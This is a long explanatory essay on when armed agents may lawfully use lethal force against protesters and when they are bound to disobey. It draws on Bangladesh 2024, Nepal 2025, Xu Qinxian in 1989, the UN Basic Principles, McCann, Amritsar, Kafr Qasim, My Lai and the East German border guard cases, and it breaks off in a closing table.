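# When armed agents should refuse or delay lethal force against civilians

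## The order to fire on a crowd and the possible answers to it

Governments that face large protests sometimes order soldiers or police to shoot at the protesters. Some units have obeyed and killed hundreds. Others have refused, stalled, or done something milder than they were ordered to do. Armed agents are people who carry weapons for a state and act under orders, mainly soldiers, police and members of paramilitary forces. Lethal force is force intended or likely to kill, above all live ammunition.

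Two recent uprisings and one older trial show in unusual detail how such orders work. In Bangladesh, in July and August 2024, student protests over a quota for public-service jobs grew into a movement that brought down the government. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) estimates in its *Fact-Finding Report* (2025) that as many as 1,400 people may have died. In Nepal, at least 77 people died on 8 and 9 September 2025 during protests against corruption and a ban on several social media platforms. In November 2025, a six-hour recording of the trial of Xu Qinxian appeared online, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China. Xu was the Chinese general who balked in May 1989 at leading his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen Square protesters.

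### How an order reaches the person with the rifle

A political leader usually sets an aim, such as keeping a highway open or a parliament building safe. Ministers and senior commanders then decide which units to send, which weapons they carry, and what permission they have to use them. A local commander chooses when to give the order to fire. The person with the rifle decides whether to shoot, and at whom.

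In Bangladesh, the home affairs minister held evening meetings of a Core Committee at his residence with the heads of the police, the paramilitary forces and the intelligence services. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, and her office also dealt with senior security officials in person and by telephone. Senior officials told OHCHR that at the committee's meeting on 18 July, the minister directed the border guards to use more lethal force. The next day, border guards, police and others shot at crowds in several parts of Dhaka, including the Rampura district. On 20 July, again in Rampura, a witness heard an executive magistrate, a civilian official, order soldiers to "shoot to confirm two or three bodies". The soldiers fired warning shots, then aimed at people.

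Nepal's chain of command is harder to follow because each official in it describes giving a milder order than the one the police carried out. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, told the official inquiry that the government's instruction was to prioritize restrained force and minimize deaths, according to Infobae's *Un informe del Gobierno recomienda juzgar al ex primer ministro Sharma Oli* (2026). The Tribune's *Nepal to publish high-level investigation report on September Gen-Z protest* reports that his home minister, Ramesh Lekhak, denied ordering anyone to fire and said the police chief needs no order from him to use force.

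The fullest account comes from Chhabilal Rijal, the civil servant who ran Kathmandu's district administration as chief district officer at the time. Onlinekhabar's *तत्कालीन सीडीओको बयान* (2026) printed his statement. Rijal said that at a home ministry meeting on the evening before the protest, the police chief asked for clear instructions on what to do if force became unavoidable. The police chief was told to use minimum force, step by step, and to use necessary force with care if people still broke into the restricted zone or turned to rioting and arson. The next day Rijal gave verbal permission for rubber bullets aimed below the knee. He said he then heard the police chief and another senior officer tell their men over the radio to open fire as needed to bring the situation under control.

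The Straits Times' *Nepal's ex-police chief ordered lethal force in protest* summarises a BBC investigation that found a similar message. Ten minutes after a curfew took effect, someone using the police chief's call sign told officers to "deploy necessary force". Officers on the ground had repeatedly asked to use lethal force before then. The chief did not deny giving the order. The police said a security committee under a senior civil servant had authorised it first.

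None of these men is a disinterested witness. The police had arrested Oli, Lekhak and Rijal by the beginning of April 2026, according to Dawn's *Nepal arrests ex-official over crackdown on protests* (2026). Still, some of their accounts may be true. An order to use "necessary" force doesn't settle whether to shoot, so everyone who repeated it left that decision to somebody further down the chain of command. A minister can give this order and sincerely believe that he has urged restraint. An officer who has asked several times for permission to shoot, and then hears the same words on the radio, will probably take them as a yes. Nepal's inquiry commission accordingly wanted investigations of those who ordered force, those who carried out the order and those who made no effort to stop it, according to The Indian Express' *Gen Z protest deaths in Nepal*. The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis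 to prosecute security chiefs over September killings* (2026) reports that the panel reached this finding partly because nobody could identify who had fired the fatal shots.

Former officials in Bangladesh also claimed that the leaders had called for restraint and that men in the field had overstepped. OHCHR did not believe them. Several forces had behaved in much the same way over a sustained period, in Dhaka and across the country, and it seemed very unlikely that all of them had ignored the same instruction.

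People at different levels also see different things. A minister reads intelligence summaries and knows what is happening in other cities, but he cannot tell which person in a crowd is holding a brick. A soldier can see the brick but may not know whether the building behind him is on fire. The soldier may assume that his superiors have checked that the crowd is dangerous, while they assume that he will shoot only at people who are, so nobody checks. But leaders sometimes fail to stop killings they know about. Bangladesh's home affairs minister visited Jatrabari, a part of Dhaka where the police were killing protesters, and a video that OHCHR authenticated shows a local police commander telling him that the police were shooting people dead.

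### Soldiers, police and paramilitary forces

Soldiers train mainly to defeat an enemy who shoots back, and they carry weapons suited to that. The Bangladeshi army's standard rifle can kill or seriously injure a person more than 600 metres away, so a bullet that misses its target in a city street can still hit someone far behind it. Police train mainly to keep order and make arrests, and they usually have options between a shouted warning and live fire, including batons, shields, and less-lethal weapons such as tear gas and rubber bullets. Less-lethal weapons are meant to stop people without killing them, but they can still kill.

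Paramilitary forces do police work with military weapons and often under military officers. In Border Guard Bangladesh, for example, army officers on secondment fill the posts from major upwards. The government built up the force's capacity for riot control without giving it less-lethal weapons. A senior security official described the difference between such agencies and ordinary police as "one bullet, one man dead." The force's own director-general told OHCHR that it was a combat force and unsuited to law enforcement.

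The categories of security force overlap in practice. The police unit that guarded Nepal's parliament had 96 members, and its commander said its weapons included military rifles and submachine guns as well as pistols and gas guns. The type of force also does not predict how it will behave. OHCHR found fewer cases of unlawful force by the Bangladeshi army than by the other security forces, and linked the difference to growing resistance among officers and soldiers to firing on protesters.

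The duty to obey also differs between forces. In most countries a soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits a crime, and a military court can imprison him. A police officer who disobeys is more likely to be disciplined or dismissed. Paramilitary forces may come under either system, depending on the country. In Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with its own militia, the Basij, carried out much of the killing of protesters in January 2026. Its intelligence organisation publicly threatened to prosecute disobedience. Ynet's *Cracks behind the uniforms* also relays what it calls unconfirmed reports of confidential directives to arrest anyone who refused an order and bring him before a special military court.

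### Refusal, delay and qualified compliance

Refusal means openly declining to carry out an order. In August 1968, forty-three Black soldiers at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas, refused to board a plane to Chicago for riot-control duty. The Zinn Education Project's *August 23, 1968* counts this among the largest demonstrations of dissent in American military history.

Delay means putting off carrying out an order to gain information, confirmation or a change of mind. A lieutenant who asks headquarters to repeat the order and say who authorised it is delaying, even if he means to obey once he has an answer.

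Qualified compliance means carrying out part of an order, or carrying it out by less dangerous means. One mid-level army commander in Bangladesh told his officers to shoot only at "miscreants", a vague word that they could interpret narrowly. OHCHR could not establish what orders the army had received from above, so it is uncertain how far he was softening them.

Some conduct is hard to fit under any of these terms. On 3 August 2024, junior officers told the head of the Bangladeshi army that they did not want to shoot at protesters. The next day, he and the head of the border guards agreed with the prime minister on a plan to stop a mass march into central Dhaka, by force if necessary, and he was among those who assured her that the city could be held. When the march came, the police fired and killed many people, while the army and the border guards largely stood by and let the crowds through,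 although soldiers did shoot in at least one place. This was mostly unannounced inaction, and it counts as defection, in which members of the security forces withdraw their obedience in ways that range from staying in barracks to joining the protesters.

A single person can also do several of these things in one afternoon. At about 4 p.m. on 18 May 1989, according to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*, senior officers of the Beijing Military Region ordered General Xu to deploy his 38th Group Army in the capital and enforce martial law. Joseph Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026) reconstructs what Xu did next from the trial recording and other sources. Xu said he disagreed because the protests were a political matter that needed political means. He suggested that higher bodies review the decision, which looks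 like delay. He said he was unwilling to take part, which looks like refusal. Then he passed the order to his troops by telephone. The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to change his mind, and he began giving instructions for the move, unaware that his superiors had already decided to remove him from command.

At his trial Xu denied that he had refused the order. Human Rights in China says without qualification that he refused, and that he was sentenced to five years in prison. Torigian is more cautious, because the prosecutors had political reasons to exaggerate what Xu had said and Xu had every reason to play it down. Xu objected to an order to move an army, more than two weeks before the killings of 3 and 4 June. People high in the chain of command may therefore have to decide before anyone has mentioned shooting.

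### The square after curfew

Real cases have disputed facts, so this section uses an invented one. A government has imposed a curfew on a city. Two thousand people have stayed in a square after it began, facing a platoon of thirty soldiers with rifles, led by a lieutenant. Some people in the crowd are throwing stones. One soldier reports a man with a gun, but nobody else in the platoon has seen him, and nobody has fired a shot. An order then comes over the radio to clear the square with live fire within ten minutes.

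This is close to what happened in Kathmandu. One large difference is that the Nepalese officers had asked for permission to shoot, whereas the platoon did not ask for its order. The lieutenant does not know whether the man exists, whether he is holding a gun or a telephone, or whether whoever gave the order knows of some danger outside the square. He can see, however, that the order does not match the reported threat, because it covers two thousand people and the report concerns one man. Shooting that man would not clear the square.

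The lieutenant can err by firing when he should not or by holding back when people need protection. On 5 August 2024 Border Guard Bangladesh faced crowds in two places, and the incidents show how alike these two situations can look to armed guards. At Gowainghat, in the north-east, several hundred people, some with sticks, gathered near a border guard compound to celebrate the prime minister's departure. The guards shot into the crowd and killed at least five people, including two boys aged 12 and 15. Their command said that they had feared an attack on the compound, where their families lived. Eyewitness testimony indicated that nobody had posed an imminent threat to life, and the force reported no injuries among its members.

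At Sreepur, north of Dhaka, protesters allegedly surrounded buses full of border guards, locked the doors and tried to set the buses on fire. The crowd reportedly beat one guard to death. The guards fired, and six people died, according to media reports. OHCHR could not determine how much of the shooting was justified self-defence, but it confirmed that one of the wounded was a man returning from a shop. Crowds can pose a real danger to armed agents, and the guards on those buses might have burned if they had held their fire. *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (UN Geneva, 2025) cites the Bangladeshi police's count of 44 of their own killed over the weeks of unrest.

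Mistakenly holding back can harm people in the crowd as well as soldiers. When supporters of Bangladesh's ruling party attacked student protesters with weapons in mid-July, the police consistently failed to intervene, and on several later occasions soldiers stood by while the police shot protesters unlawfully. In the square, a real gunman might be aiming at the demonstrators beside him.

### Lawful force, binding orders and the right thing to do

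People who argue about such cases often treat three separate questions as one: whether the force is lawful, whether the order is binding, and what the person who receives it should do.

Whether the force is lawful depends mainly on the facts in the square. International human rights standards allow armed agents to shoot at people only to counter a grave and imminent danger, broadly a threat of death or serious injury. A soldier could lawfully shoot a man who is about to fire into the crowd, even without an order. The rest of the crowd does not pose such a threat by breaking a curfew, and an order to fire does not change that.

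Whether the order binds depends on who gave it, what it requires, and whether an ordinary soldier could be expected to recognise it as unlawful. Many legal systems can excuse a soldier for obeying an unlawful order unless it was manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be obvious to any ordinary person who received it. A court could therefore find a shooting unlawful and still acquit the soldier who fired on orders.

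Settling the legal question does not settle what the person should do. Suppose the platoon had received a lawful and binding order by radio to clear the square with shields and batons. A soldier who thought the army had no business settling a political quarrel might still conclude that he ought to stay out of it and accept the punishment. Xu's objection was roughly of this kind. By his own account, he never doubted that the Communist Party commanded the army. He thought the decision to send troops was wrong, and he warned that if they carried it out badly they would go down in history as villains.

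## When the law permits lethal force against people in a crowd

Before deciding whether he must obey an order to fire, an armed agent needs to know whether he could lawfully fire without one, because the order does not change the right to life of the person he would shoot.

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life and forbids states to kill people arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors the treaty, explains it in documents called general comments. *General comment No. 36* (2018) covers the right to life, and *General comment No. 37* (2020) covers peaceful assembly. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) set more detailed rules for police and protect officials who refuse orders that break those rules.

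Neither the Basic Principles nor the general comments are treaties. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, counts the work of such committees as soft law, meaning texts that influence how binding rules develop but lack the same force. A government can therefore dispute their details. Their core is harder to dispute, because the treaty itself bans arbitrary killing and the Committee relied on the Basic Principles to explain what that ban means.

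### Why soldiers at a protest follow policing rules

Policing rules are the human rights rules on force outside armed conflict, and they allow killing only as a last resort to protect life. The United Nations principles on the use of force cover everyone who exercises police powers, including soldiers in countries where the military does so. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states should not use the military to police assemblies, but that if they do so in exceptional circumstances, the soldiers must have human rights training and follow the same rules as the police.

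A state of emergency changes little. Principle 8 does not allow political instability or any other emergency to justify departing from the principles, and no government may suspend article 6. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that an emergency threatening the life of the nation may be relevant to whether a killing was arbitrary. It does not say how much difference this can make, and a government could try to exaggerate it.

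The law permits more lethal force in an armed conflict. International law generally reserves that term for fighting between states, or for sustained fighting that involves an organised armed group, so a riot does not qualify. A soldier in an armed conflict may attack an enemy fighter who is not threatening anybody at the time. He may also attack knowing that some civilians will probably die, provided that their deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Policing rules make no allowance for military advantage.

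The UN Human Rights Committee says that policing rules still govern force at a peaceful assembly, even in a country at war. Civilians in the crowd lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and marching in support of the rebels does not count as taking a direct part. If rebel fighters are in the crowd, soldiers may be able to attack them under the laws of war, but the people beside them remain civilians, and the soldiers must take precautions to spare them.

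Governments often claim that terrorists have infiltrated a protest. If this is true, the law may permit an attack on the infiltrators during an armed conflict. Outside an armed conflict, a man with a rifle in the crowd is a criminal suspect, and the police may shoot him only if the danger he poses meets the ordinary test for lethal force.

### The test for firing at a person

Principle 9 of the United Nations text contains the main test. Officials may fire at a person to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also fire to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life, to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person from escaping. In all these cases, milder means must be insufficient. Officials may shoot to kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

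The difference between shooting to stop someone and shooting to kill matters when a man is swinging an iron bar that could break an officer's arm but probably won't kill the officer. The officer may be allowed to shoot to stop the man if nothing milder will work, but he isn't allowed to try to kill him. With a military rifle the difference is small, since a bullet in the thigh can also be fatal.

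To justify lethal force, a threat must be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee says officials may not use potentially lethal force to stop an escaping convict who poses no serious and imminent threat to anyone. Fear that today's peaceful march will encourage a riot next week does not justify such force either, because the riot is not imminent.

National law must also authorise the force, in terms precise enough to prevent arbitrary use. But a killing that national law authorises can still be arbitrary under the treaty.

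Necessity requires that no less harmful means would achieve the lawful aim. If officers can protect themselves from a man with a knife by closing a gate, they may not shoot him. Proportionality requires that the harm done not exceed what the aim can justify, and it can forbid force that is necessary. If shooting a fleeing looter is the only way to recover a stolen television, the shooting is necessary but disproportionate, because recovering a television can't justify killing someone.

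Principle 10 requires officials to identify themselves and give a clear warning that they intend to fire, with enough time for people to act on it. They may skip the warning if it would put them or others at risk of death or serious harm, or if it would be clearly pointless. These exceptions cover an officer facing a gunman who has already taken aim, but not one facing a crowd that has sat down in the road.

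The UN Human Rights Committee also says officials policing an assembly may fire only at specific individuals, and only when this is necessary to confront an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It applies the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets. It forbids indiscriminate fire, fully automatic fire, and the use of fully autonomous weapons to police assemblies.

### Breaking up a crowd

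Commanders who order their forces to fire on protesters usually want to clear a place, and the rules on this are stricter than many of them seem to assume. Under Principle 13 of the United Nations text, officials dispersing an unlawful but non-violent assembly must avoid force or, where that is not practicable, keep it to the minimum. Under Principle 14, they may use firearms against a violent assembly only when less dangerous means are not practicable and the conditions in Principle 9 are also met. Even when a crowd is violent, therefore, an officer may shoot only if he or she can identify somebody who presents a grave danger.

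The UN Human Rights Committee says officials must never use firearms simply to disperse an assembly. It also limits when authorities may disperse one at all. They may do so if the assembly is no longer peaceful as a whole, or if there is clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence that they can't reasonably deal with by milder steps, such as arresting particular people. As a rule, they may disperse a peaceful crowd that blocks traffic only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". They may not use force likely to cause more than negligible injury against people who resist passively, for example by refusing to stand up.

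### Honest mistakes and bad planning

An armed agent can follow this test and still kill someone who posed no danger. The leading judgment on such mistakes is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1995), which concerned a shooting in Gibraltar rather than a protest. British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. Their superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The soldiers fired when the suspects made what looked like threatening movements. The suspects turned out to have no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

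The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot to save lives. It held that force can be justified if it rests on an honest belief that the person using it has good reasons to hold at the time, even if the belief proves wrong. The soldiers' own actions therefore did not violate the right to life.

The Court still found the United Kingdom in breach because of how the authorities had run the operation. They could have stopped the suspects at the border but didn't. A soldier who looked briefly at the car had in effect reported that he couldn't rule out a bomb, but the men who fired were told that there definitely was one. Those men had also trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. In the Court's view, the authorities had made the killings almost unavoidable by presenting guesses as certainties to soldiers with this training.

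The judges in *Case of McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* split ten to nine. Ryssdal, Bernhardt and seven other dissenting judges agreed with the majority about the soldiers but rejected its view of the planning. They pointed out that a jury in Gibraltar had already heard 79 witnesses over 19 days. They had a point about hindsight, since the authorities had limited intelligence and were dealing with experienced bombers. But the right to life would seem to mean little if a state could escape responsibility by giving honest soldiers bad information.

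The same duty of precaution applies to protests. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to plan operations to minimise the risk to life, and to give crowd-control forces less-lethal means and protective equipment so they don't need to resort to lethal force. A state may breach this duty before anyone fires, for example if a minister sends men with rifles and no shields to face a hostile crowd.

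### Looser rules and the case for them

Some rules are more permissive. The European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty applied in the McCann case, allows force that is absolutely necessary to defend people from violence, to make a lawful arrest, or to quell a riot or insurrection, as Saxon sets out. The European Court of Human Rights reads this list mainly as describing when officials may use force that might unintentionally cause death, and it requires absolute necessity in each case, so the clause on riots is not a licence to shoot rioters.

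National laws can be even looser. Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for a concerted effort on domestic laws about lethal force by police. The UN Human Rights Committee objects in particular to laws that let officials use "all necessary force" to disperse assemblies, or simply "shoot for the legs". The radio message telling police in Kathmandu to "deploy necessary force" in September 2025 was uncomfortably close to the first phrase.

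A century ago, Britain applied a looser standard across its empire. The India Office (1920), the London ministry responsible for India, described the government's policy for soldiers suppressing disorder as the use of the minimum force necessary. Although this wording resembles the modern rule, the force only had to be necessary for restoring order, so soldiers could shoot if a crowd would not leave without some shooting.

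Two incidents at Amritsar, in the Punjab, on 10 April 1919 show how this worked. A crowd angry at the deportation of two political leaders tried to cross the railway into the district where British officials lived and worked. People in the crowd threw stones at a small group of mounted soldiers and drove them back. Two of the soldiers dismounted and fired three or four shots each, killing or wounding three or four people. About an hour later, after repeated warnings, a crowd rushed another group of soldiers, who fired and caused between 20 and 30 casualties.

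The official inquiry under Lord Hunter found both shootings justified. It called the first "absolutely necessary", largely because the soldiers had to keep the crowd out of the district. Under the modern rules, holding a bridge would not be enough to justify lethal force. The soldiers would need to show that the particular people they shot were about to kill or seriously injure someone. They might have been able to show this for the first shooting, since heavy stones can kill and the soldiers were already retreating. It would be much harder for the second, where the number of casualties suggests that they fired at the crowd generally.

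The best argument for the looser rule is that waiting can also lead to deaths. In April 1919 rioters in the town of Viramgam attacked a government office, drove out its defenders and burned an official alive. The Hunter Committee thought that greater force earlier might have prevented the murder. The India Office added that rigid rules, or excessive criticism afterwards, would hamper officers acting in a crisis.

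This argument deserves some weight, but Viramgam is a poor example of it. The rioters there were setting fire to occupied buildings, so the strict rule would also have allowed the police to shoot at those endangering lives. A looser rule makes a difference mainly when the people in front of the soldiers are not threatening anyone's life, which is also when it is hardest to defend.

### Amritsar, 13 April 1919

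Three days after the shootings at the railway, Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led troops to the Jallianwala Bagh, an enclosed ground in the same city where thousands had gathered for a meeting. According to the India Office, which relied on the Hunter Committee's findings, he had 50 men with rifles. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes and stopped when their ammunition was nearly gone. The shooting killed an estimated 379 people and wounded perhaps three times as many. According to 1914-1918-online, Dyer estimated the crowd at about 5,000, but the official inquiry and a parallel one by the Indian National Congress gave different figures.

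Dyer had some legal basis for acting. That morning he had banned gatherings and announced that his troops would disperse them by force of arms if necessary. But his men had read out the ban in only part of the city, some distance from the meeting, and many in the crowd were villagers who had probably never heard of it. In any case, the modern rules do not permit shooting people for breaking a ban on meetings.

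There was no imminent threat either. The people in front of Dyer were apparently unarmed, had committed no violence and made no attempt to resist him. He did have good reason to fear what might come next, since rioters had committed murder and arson in Amritsar three days earlier and reports of new violence were arriving from the countryside.

Dyer gave no warning. *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre*, published by 1914-1918-online, reproduces an exchange in which he told Lord Hunter that he had opened fire immediately and didn't imagine it had taken him more than 30 seconds to decide. He also took few precautions, though he had known about the planned meeting for more than three hours and could have posted men at the entrance to turn people away. Afterwards he left without arranging any help for the wounded.

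Dyer wrote that he had used "the least amount of firing which would produce the necessary moral and widespread effect". He explained that he was no longer trying merely to disperse the crowd, but to make an impression on the whole of the Punjab. He was claiming to have met the requirement of necessity. If the aim is to frighten a province, killing hundreds of people may be the least force that will achieve it. The law therefore has to restrict the aim first, and then restrict force to what that aim requires.

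Dyer's conduct also broke the looser rule of his own time. The India Office accepted that he might have needed to do some firing to clear the ground, but found that he had not tried to find out how little force would be enough. The Government of India concluded that he had gone beyond what any reasonable man could have thought necessary, although it also believed that the shooting had discouraged further disorder. Some senior officers defended him for that reason. The Southland Times' *Punjab Rebellion* (1920) quotes a former commander-in-chief in India who called his action "absolutely essential". Even if the shooting did discourage disorder, policing rules do not allow soldiers to deter others by killing people who threaten nobody.

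### The test in the square

The lieutenant in the hypothetical case has orders to clear two thousand people from a square within ten minutes, using live fire. The curfew does not help justify that order, because breaking the curfew endangers nobody's life.

The stones do not justify firing on the crowd either. Most stones thrown from a distance will not kill a soldier who has a helmet and can step back. If someone drops a paving slab from a roof onto the soldiers, or several people beat a soldier who has fallen, the lieutenant may be able to order fire at those attackers, but only if nothing milder will stop them. He still could not order fire at the people behind them.

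A platoon without shields or tear gas has fewer alternatives to shooting when somebody attacks it. That may make it lawful to shoot at an attacker when it otherwise wouldn't be, but it doesn't make the rest of the crowd any more dangerous. The blame for the missing equipment lies with the platoon's superiors.

A soldier who honestly and reasonably believes that the man with the supposed gun is about to fire may shoot him, even if the gun turns out to be a telephone. A single unconfirmed report that the man is holding something probably isn't enough to make that belief reasonable. If he raises a weapon towards the soldiers or the demonstrators, a soldier may shoot him, and need not shout a warning if it would give him time to fire first.

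If headquarters had learned of a bomb under the square, that would be a good reason to hurry people out, but shooting those who stayed would not protect them from the bomb.

If the country were in an armed conflict and the man belonged to the rebel forces, the law might allow soldiers to attack him before he raised his gun, provided they took precautions and did not expect to cause excessive harm to the people around him. The order to clear the square with live fire would still be unlawful, because nearly everyone it covers is a civilian.

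## When the law requires a subordinate to disobey

An order to clear the square with live fire is unlawful, but a lieutenant who obeyed it might still escape conviction by pleading that a superior ordered the act. The legal duty to disobey comes from the limits of this superior-orders defence. In *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (2018), law professor Anthony Colangelo describes it as a duty to refuse any order that a court could punish the subordinate for carrying out.

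### Three ways to treat obedience

Some legal systems used to excuse obedience completely. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim argued in 1906 that soldiers who break the laws of war on their government's orders are not war criminals. The British army's legal manual contained the same rule from 1914 until 1944. The rule spares soldiers from judging their superiors, but it means that only the people at the top can be held responsible for a crime, and they are usually the hardest to put on trial.

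The opposite approach allows no defence, although a judge may give a lighter sentence to someone who acted on orders. Under this rule, a court could convict a private for obeying an order whose legal flaw only an expert would have noticed.

Many countries now take a middle position and allow the defence of superior orders unless the order was manifestly unlawful. A German court in Leipzig applied similar reasoning in 1921 when it tried two naval lieutenants whose submarine had sunk a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, and then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. Their captain had ordered the shooting, but the court convicted them because everyone at sea knew that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was a crime.

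### Nuremberg, the Rome Statute and the rules for police

Before the Allies tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, they ruled out obedience to orders as a defence. Under Article 8 of the tribunal's charter, which Colangelo quotes, orders could not free a defendant from responsibility but might reduce his punishment. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who had run the high command of the German armed forces, said he had followed Hitler's orders. The judges refused to reduce his sentence, and he was hanged.

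This rule is easier to accept for a field marshal than for a conscript. The Nuremberg judges wrote that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". Lawyers now usually treat threats against the subordinate as a separate defence, duress. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal considered this defence in the case of the soldier Dražen Erdemović.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, brought back a limited defence. Under Article 33, someone who commits a crime on the orders of a government or a superior is responsible for it unless he meets all three of these conditions:

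- He had a legal obligation to obey.
- He did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article adds that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is mainly for people accused of war crimes.

A soldier who shoots protesters in peacetime could therefore hardly ever use the defence in Article 33. Without an armed conflict, the killings are not war crimes. They may be crimes against humanity if they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, but the article rules out the defence for those crimes. Otherwise, the case will normally belong in a national court, under national law.

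Under Principle 25 of the United Nations' Basic Principles for police, governments are not to prosecute or discipline officials who refuse an order to use force because it would break the principles, or who report other officials for such force. Under Principle 26, officials cannot claim superior orders as a defence if the force killed or seriously injured someone, and they knew the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse it. The superiors who gave the order are also responsible.

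An officer can claim protection under Principle 25 for refusing an order that breaks the rules, even if the violation is not obvious and he would probably escape punishment for obeying. But an officer whose government ignores the principles may still lose his job or his freedom.

### Kafr Qasim, 1956

The best-known judgment on manifestly unlawful orders concerns a curfew. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula, Israeli commanders worried that Jordan might join the war. Colonel Issachar Shadmi brought the night curfew forward to five in the afternoon in a group of Arab villages inside Israel, near the Jordanian border. Many villagers were at work in the fields or in other towns.

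Major Shmuel Malinki commanded the Border Police battalion assigned to enforce the curfew. He later testified that Shadmi wanted it enforced by shooting rather than arrests. He said that when he asked about people who came home unaware of the change, Shadmi answered with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on him". Shadmi denied this. Malinki told his officers to shoot anyone found outdoors after five, and when they asked about returning workers, he made no exception.

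At about half past four, a sergeant told the village head of Kafr Qasim about the new curfew. The village head replied that several hundred people were away at work and he couldn't warn them in time. The sergeant assured him that they would be allowed through. After five o'clock, a platoon under Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan stopped villagers coming home on bicycles, carts and trucks, and shot them. The police killed nearly fifty people, including women and children.

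Platoons in neighbouring villages had the same order, but their officers let latecomers go home. This is good evidence that an ordinary officer could see what was wrong with the order, even on the first day of a war and after a briefing that allowed little mercy.

In 1958 an Israeli military court convicted eight of the eleven men on trial. Israeli law already denied the defence of superior orders to anyone who obeyed a manifestly unlawful order, and the court explained that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly "like a black flag" above it. A technical flaw that only a lawyer would spot is not enough. The order must be so plainly criminal that it offends anyone who is not blind or heartless.

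Malinki received seventeen years in prison and Dahan fifteen, but after several sentence reductions all the convicted men were free by 1960. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of murder, convicted him only of exceeding his authority over the curfew, and fined him a coin of almost no value.

### My Lai, 1968

American law uses a similar test. *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* (2017), by the former military prosecutor John Ford, quotes a rule for courts-martial under which the defence of following orders fails if the accused knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

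The leading case concerns the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai, where American soldiers killed between 350 and 500 civilians on 16 March 1968. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, had his men herd villagers into a ditch and shoot them. He said his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told him there were no civilians in My Lai and had ordered him to kill every living thing. Medina denied it. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people.

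On appeal, his lawyers argued that the test was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary intelligence. One of the three appeal judges had some sympathy with this and wanted a test based on the least perceptive soldiers. The court upheld the conviction because, as Ford recounts, it found that even the most ignorant man in the army would have known that he could not kill people unable to defend themselves.

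Others at My Lai recognised the crime. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner in Calley's platoon, testified that he had refused to fire into the ditch. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air and landed between a group of American soldiers and some villagers sheltering in a bunker. He told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. He then called in other helicopters to fly the villagers out. His crew also pulled a living child from the ditch. Thompson reported the killings to his superiors, who soon ordered a ceasefire.

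A soldier can satisfy the duty to disobey by not shooting, as Maples did. Thompson had received no order to kill anyone, and he did far more than that duty requires.

### The East German border guards

Dahan and Calley had broken the laws of their own countries, but the East German guards who shot people trying to cross the Berlin Wall could point to a law that seemed to permit the shootings. A 1982 statute allowed guards to use firearms to prevent certain serious crimes, and East Germany treated some escape attempts, such as those made with a ladder, as such crimes.

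In December 1984 two East German guards fired bursts from automatic rifles at Michael-Horst Schmidt, an unarmed twenty-year-old who was climbing the Berlin Wall with a ladder, and killed him. The guards stood trial after German reunification, and in 1992 Germany's highest criminal court upheld their convictions. It held that a state could not justify killing unarmed people merely for trying to leave. East Germany had joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the court also thought that East Germany's own statute, read in light of human rights, did not permit the shooting.

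Convicting the young East German border guards who fired was harder to justify. Their schools and officers had taught them that people who fled were criminals, and the state rewarded guards who stopped them. In 1996 Germany's Constitutional Court accepted that a grave wrong was not necessarily obvious to such a soldier. It still upheld the convictions, because killing an unarmed fugitive with sustained fire was so terrible that even an indoctrinated person should have recognised that it was wrong. The European Court of Human Rights upheld another guard's conviction in 2001, holding that even a private soldier could not blindly follow orders that flagrantly violated human rights.

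These courts were probably describing what guards should have seen more than what most of them did see. They seem to have allowed for this in sentencing, since many of the guards received short, suspended terms. But their reasoning means a soldier can't rely on an emergency decree that lets him shoot people for breaking a curfew. The decree may protect him while the government that issued it lasts, but a later court may ignore it.

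### Orders that are unlawful but not obviously so

Many orders are less clear than these. Suppose headquarters tells the lieutenant that a man on a roof is a sniper and orders him to shoot. The man is holding a camera on a tripod, but the lieutenant can't tell from the ground. If headquarters has no good grounds for its claim, the order is unlawful, but the lieutenant can't easily know that.

Military law generally pushes a subordinate towards obeying. In the United States, courts presume that a superior officer's order is lawful. *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (Dan Maurer, 2024) adds that only illegality gives a soldier legal grounds to refuse. American army doctrine also tells soldiers to reject immoral orders, but a soldier who rejects a lawful order on moral grounds has no legal defence.

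| What a court later decides about the order | If he obeyed | If he refused |
|---|---|---|
| It was lawful | He committed no crime | The court can convict him of disobedience, even if he sincerely thought it unlawful |
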